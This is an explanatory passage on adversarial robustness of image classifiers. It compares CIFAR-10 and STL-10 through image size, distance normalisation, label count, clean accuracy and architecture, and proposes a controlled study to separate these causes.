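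| Copied pixels | 2.17 | 0.0130 | 3.3/255 |
| Grey border | 0.72 | 0.0043 | 3.3/255 |
| New detail | 0.72 | 0.0043 | 1.1/255 |

When each pixel is copied into nine, the attacker has to change nine values to get the effect of one, so the L2 distance triples even though the network solves the same problem in the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ corrects for this. If a grey border is added instead, the L2 distance needs no correction, and dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ makes the network look three times as fragile as it is.

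The L-infinity distance is sensible in both of these cases, but it falls to a third when the network uses new detail. Each gradient entry is then a third as large, but there are nine times as many entries, so the sum of their absolute values triples. An attacker who may change every pixel value slightly gains from having more values to change. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) is about this connection between image size and the gradient.

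Real photographs combine these cases. Neighbouring pixels in an STL-10 picture are often nearly the same, as in the first case, and parts of the background may hardly matter, as in the second. STL-10 pictures also contain texture that CIFAR-10 pictures are too small to show. No single power of $n$ corrects for this mixture, so a study should report distances in both forms and treat a ranking as unresolved if it depends on which form is used.

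### Does image size itself make a network easier to fool?

One line of theory says that adversarial examples are unavoidable in large pictures. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider pictures with values between 0 and 1 and any classifier that assigns less than half of all possible pictures to a given class. A picture from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

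$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of them. This holds for any image size, but larger images have more values, so a change of the same length alters each value less. The typical change per value is 4.6/255 at CIFAR-10's size and 1.5/255 at STL-10's.

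However, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that photographs are far from evenly spread. They enclosed the pictures of each class in a box and estimated its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, the sizes of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 pictures. A class confined to such a small box must have an enormous density somewhere. At the smaller size, $U$ is therefore at least $10^{1067}$, and the bound stays below zero until the change has a length of about 28, slightly more than it takes to turn a black picture mid-grey.

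The estimate of $\lambda$ is rough, since most of the pictures in each box were altered copies of a few hundred originals. But $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.002 for the theorem to imply anything about changes of length 1, so we can't use the theorem to draw conclusions about CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that confinement to a small volume is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, so their measurement doesn't show that robust classifiers exist either.

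They then tested the effect of image size directly by reducing three sets of photographs and generated images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training separate networks at each size. The larger pictures contained more detail of the same subject, unlike the MNIST digits that Shafahi and colleagues had enlarged by copying pixels. For each correctly classified picture, the researchers searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network misclassify it. They recorded the mean squared change at which the networks misclassified 90% of these pictures.

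They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as pictures grow. But mean squared change already includes a division by $n$, so the conclusion depends on the normalisation. The table converts their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of food into two other units:

| Picture size | Typical change per value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
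| 128 by 128 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 by 256 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 by 400 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

The change per value falls by more than half, while the L2 length rises by a factor of 2.6. The two measures also move in opposite directions on all three datasets when the most robust network at each size is used. The CW distances on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 show the same pattern, so image size alone could account for it.

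The two measures agree on one task, in which the networks had to tell which of ten image generators had produced a picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 became more fragile by both measures as the pictures got larger, with its L2 distance falling from 0.29 at the smallest size to 0.16 at the largest. The task probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces, which larger pictures preserve and an attacker can easily overwrite. Larger pictures can therefore make a network easier to fool regardless of the choice of units, at least where the useful information lies in fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

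The floor effect in standard evaluations can also hide differences of this kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. It also cites earlier criticism that the attack is sensitive to image resolution.

### A tenth of the labels

The number of labelled images is probably the most important difference after image size. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. In its simplest model, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The clouds are far enough apart that a single example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. To reach the same error under an L-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

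$$\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method. Going from CIFAR-10's image size to STL-10's triples $\sqrt{d}$, so a robust classifier would need about three times as many examples. STL-10 provides a tenth as many. Taken literally, the model makes STL-10 about thirty times as short of data. The number is only an illustration, because the model treats every pixel's noise as independent, but both differences work against STL-10.

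The paper's experiments on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, support the same conclusion. As the subsets grew, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A network trained on a small dataset may therefore be near its best accuracy on unmodified images, while more data would still greatly improve its accuracy under attack.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be on CIFAR-10 itself. They trained networks on only 10,000 of its images, choosing either the easiest or the hardest:

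| CIFAR-10 training images | Standard training, accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | not given | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Training on the easy images lowered robust accuracy by 12 points, about two thirds of the gap between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 in the same paper. The STL-10 networks had only half as many training images as that easy subset. Most of the gap may well come from the shortage of labels, though a random subset might behave differently from an easy one. The choice of images had a large effect under adversarial training but almost none under standard training.

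Fewer images also mean fewer training steps per epoch. Pedraza and colleagues trained for 35 epochs on both datasets, so the networks saw each image equally often. But if the batch size was the same, the STL-10 networks received a tenth as many weight updates. Nobody knows whether the number of epochs or the number of updates matters more for robustness.

### Clean accuracy

Lower ordinary accuracy also lowers robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues' plain adversarially trained networks correctly classified 87.19% of unmodified test images on CIFAR-10 and 66.95% on STL-10. The attack succeeded on 41% and 51% of these correctly classified images, respectively.

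This lets us roughly divide the 18.7-point gap into two parts. If the attack had succeeded on 41% of the correctly classified STL-10 images, as it did on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on STL-10 would have been 39.8%. About 12 points of the gap are therefore associated with lower ordinary accuracy, and 6.7 with greater vulnerability among correctly classified images. The division is only arithmetic, because the images a weaker network classifies correctly tend to be easier. The difference in vulnerability might be larger on equally difficult images.

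Accuracy on unmodified images can also make the ranking of networks depend on the attack budget. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, networks for larger images were usually more accurate on unmodified images, so they could stay ahead when the attacker was limited to very small changes. They fell behind once the attacker could change each pixel value a little more.

### Classes, architecture and preprocessing

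CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, and the tenth is frog in CIFAR-10 and monkey in STL-10. This class has only a small direct effect on average robust accuracy. If robust accuracy is 30 points lower on the tenth class than on the rest, the average falls by three points. The tenth class can also affect accuracy on the other nine, because the nearest wrong answer for a picture of a green bird may be "frog". Leaving frogs and monkeys out of the test set doesn't remove this second effect, since the network can still give those answers. A fair comparison requires training on only the nine shared classes.

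Using the same architecture for both datasets only partly controls the comparison, because the pictures differ in size. A filter of five by five pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.3% of an STL-10 picture, so it responds to different things in each. The number of weights can also change. In the classic version of LeNet, the first fully connected layer has 400 inputs for a 32 by 32 picture and 7,056 for a 96 by 96 one, which gives that layer nearly 18 times as many weights. The STL-10 network would then have far more capacity to memorise a much smaller set of images. ResNets avoid this growth by averaging over the picture before the last layer, but their filters still cover a smaller fraction of a larger picture.

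There is good evidence that architecture and dataset interact. In the resolution experiments, an EfficientNet was the most robust design for vegetable seeds at 64 pixels, and a ResNet-50 was the most robust at every larger size. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) also found that robustness varied with the dataset and the sample size. For MobileNet, a compact network, accuracy under attack ranged from 3.49% to 96.06% across the datasets and attacks tested. A difference between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with one architecture may therefore disappear or reverse with another.

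Preprocessing raises several practical questions:

- Does the attacker change the picture before or after resizing? If the network averages a 96 by 96 picture down to 32 by 32, an attack on the large picture needs three times the L2 length of an attack on the small one.
- Does the budget refer to the original colour values? Many programs first divide each value by the dataset's standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a budget of 0.3 on the new scale is only 0.075 on the original one.
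- How strong is the augmentation? The usual four-pixel shift moves a CIFAR-10 picture by up to an eighth of its width, but an STL-10 picture by only a twenty-fourth. Cropping made a large difference to robustness in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, so this could matter.

### The distribution of pixel values

Two datasets can be equally easy to classify and still differ in how robust a classifier can be. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* illustrates this with a second model, in which every input value is either +1 or −1. One training example is again enough for ordinary classification, but here it is also enough for robust classification, because the classifier can replace every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1. This undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1. No such step exists for the model with round clouds.

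MNIST resembles the model with two values, since most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. A network with the rounding step added needed far fewer MNIST examples to become robust. Photographs have many intermediate values, so the same step would destroy much of the picture.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) examines the large difference in robust accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10 by creating intermediate versions of the two datasets. Smoothing gives MNIST digits more grey values. Saturation moves the colour values of CIFAR-10 images toward 0 or 1, or toward 0.5. Both change the distribution of values but leave the subject of each image recognisable, so the labels remain valid.

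CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both consist of natural photographs, so they should differ much less than MNIST and CIFAR-10 do. But they come from different collections, and their contrast or sharpness could differ enough to matter. Applying the same degree of saturation to both would be a simple way to test how sensitive each one is.

### A study that could separate the causes

The differences can be taken apart by changing one thing at a time between CIFAR-10 and STL-10. All the networks below learn the nine shared classes, with the same architecture, learning rate and augmentation (as a share of the picture's width):

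| Condition | Source | Training images | Picture size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 32 by 32 |
| B | CIFAR-10, random subset | 4,500 | 32 by 32 |
| C | STL-10, reduced | 4,500 | 32 by 32 |
| D | STL-10, reduced and then enlarged by copying pixels | 4,500 | 96 by 96 |
| E | STL-10 | 4,500 | 96 by 96 |

Each neighbouring pair isolates one cause:

| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
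| A and B | the number of labelled images |
| B and C | the choice of photographs, including contrast, sharpness and difficulty |
| C and D | the number of pixels and the way the architecture handles them, without new detail |
| D and E | the fine detail that only the larger pictures contain |

The four differences add up to the whole difference between A and E, which makes the study easy to interpret. However, the order of the steps can affect the size of each difference. For example, the number of labels might matter more for large images than for small ones. STL-10 has no more labels to add, so it can't be used to check this, but enlarged CIFAR-10 images would allow a partial test.

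A network that averaged the copied pixels would be equally robust in C and D at a given L-infinity budget. A real network might not average them, and an attacker could then exploit patterns inside each block of copied pixels. Because the pictures in C and D contain the same information, any loss of robustness from C to D would come from the architecture and its training.

To study overfitting, the researchers would save snapshots throughout a long run of standard training and generate new adversarial examples for each one. They should compare conditions after equal numbers of epochs and also after equal numbers of weight updates, because with 100 images per batch, 35 epochs amount to 15,750 updates in condition A but only 1,575 in the others. The main result for each condition would be the change in median distance between an early snapshot and a heavily overfitted one. If that change had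 the same sign in all five conditions, its direction would not depend on image size, label count or choice of photographs. If the sign differed between A and B, the shortage of labels would be the likely reason for any disagreement between the original datasets.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* is a good model for how to repeat the runs. It held the architecture fixed, varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, trained five networks from different random starts at each size, and attacked 1,000 test images with five restarts. Five runs are barely enough to establish the direction of an effect. If training had no effect, all five differences would still have the same sign one time in 16, and all six would with six runs one time in 32. Each run in condition B should also use a new random subset, because the choice of images mattered so much for Lee and colleagues'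 adversarially trained networks.

The attack should cover a range of budgets. For networks under standard training, budgets from 0.25/255 to 4/255 would avoid most of the floor effect. Wünsch (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, avoids choosing a single budget by searching for the smallest L-infinity budget at which PGD fools the network on each image, then comparing networks by the median. The study should check these minimum budgets on the late snapshots with an attack based on logit differences. CW or FAB could supply the L2 distances, which the study would report both raw and divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

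Conditions C, D and E use the same photographs, so the researchers can compare them image by image and need fewer test images for the same precision. Five runs of each of the five conditions, with ten snapshots per run and 1,000 images per snapshot, would require 250,000 searches for each norm. That would take a lot of computation with CW at its most thorough settings but would be manageable with faster attacks on a small network.
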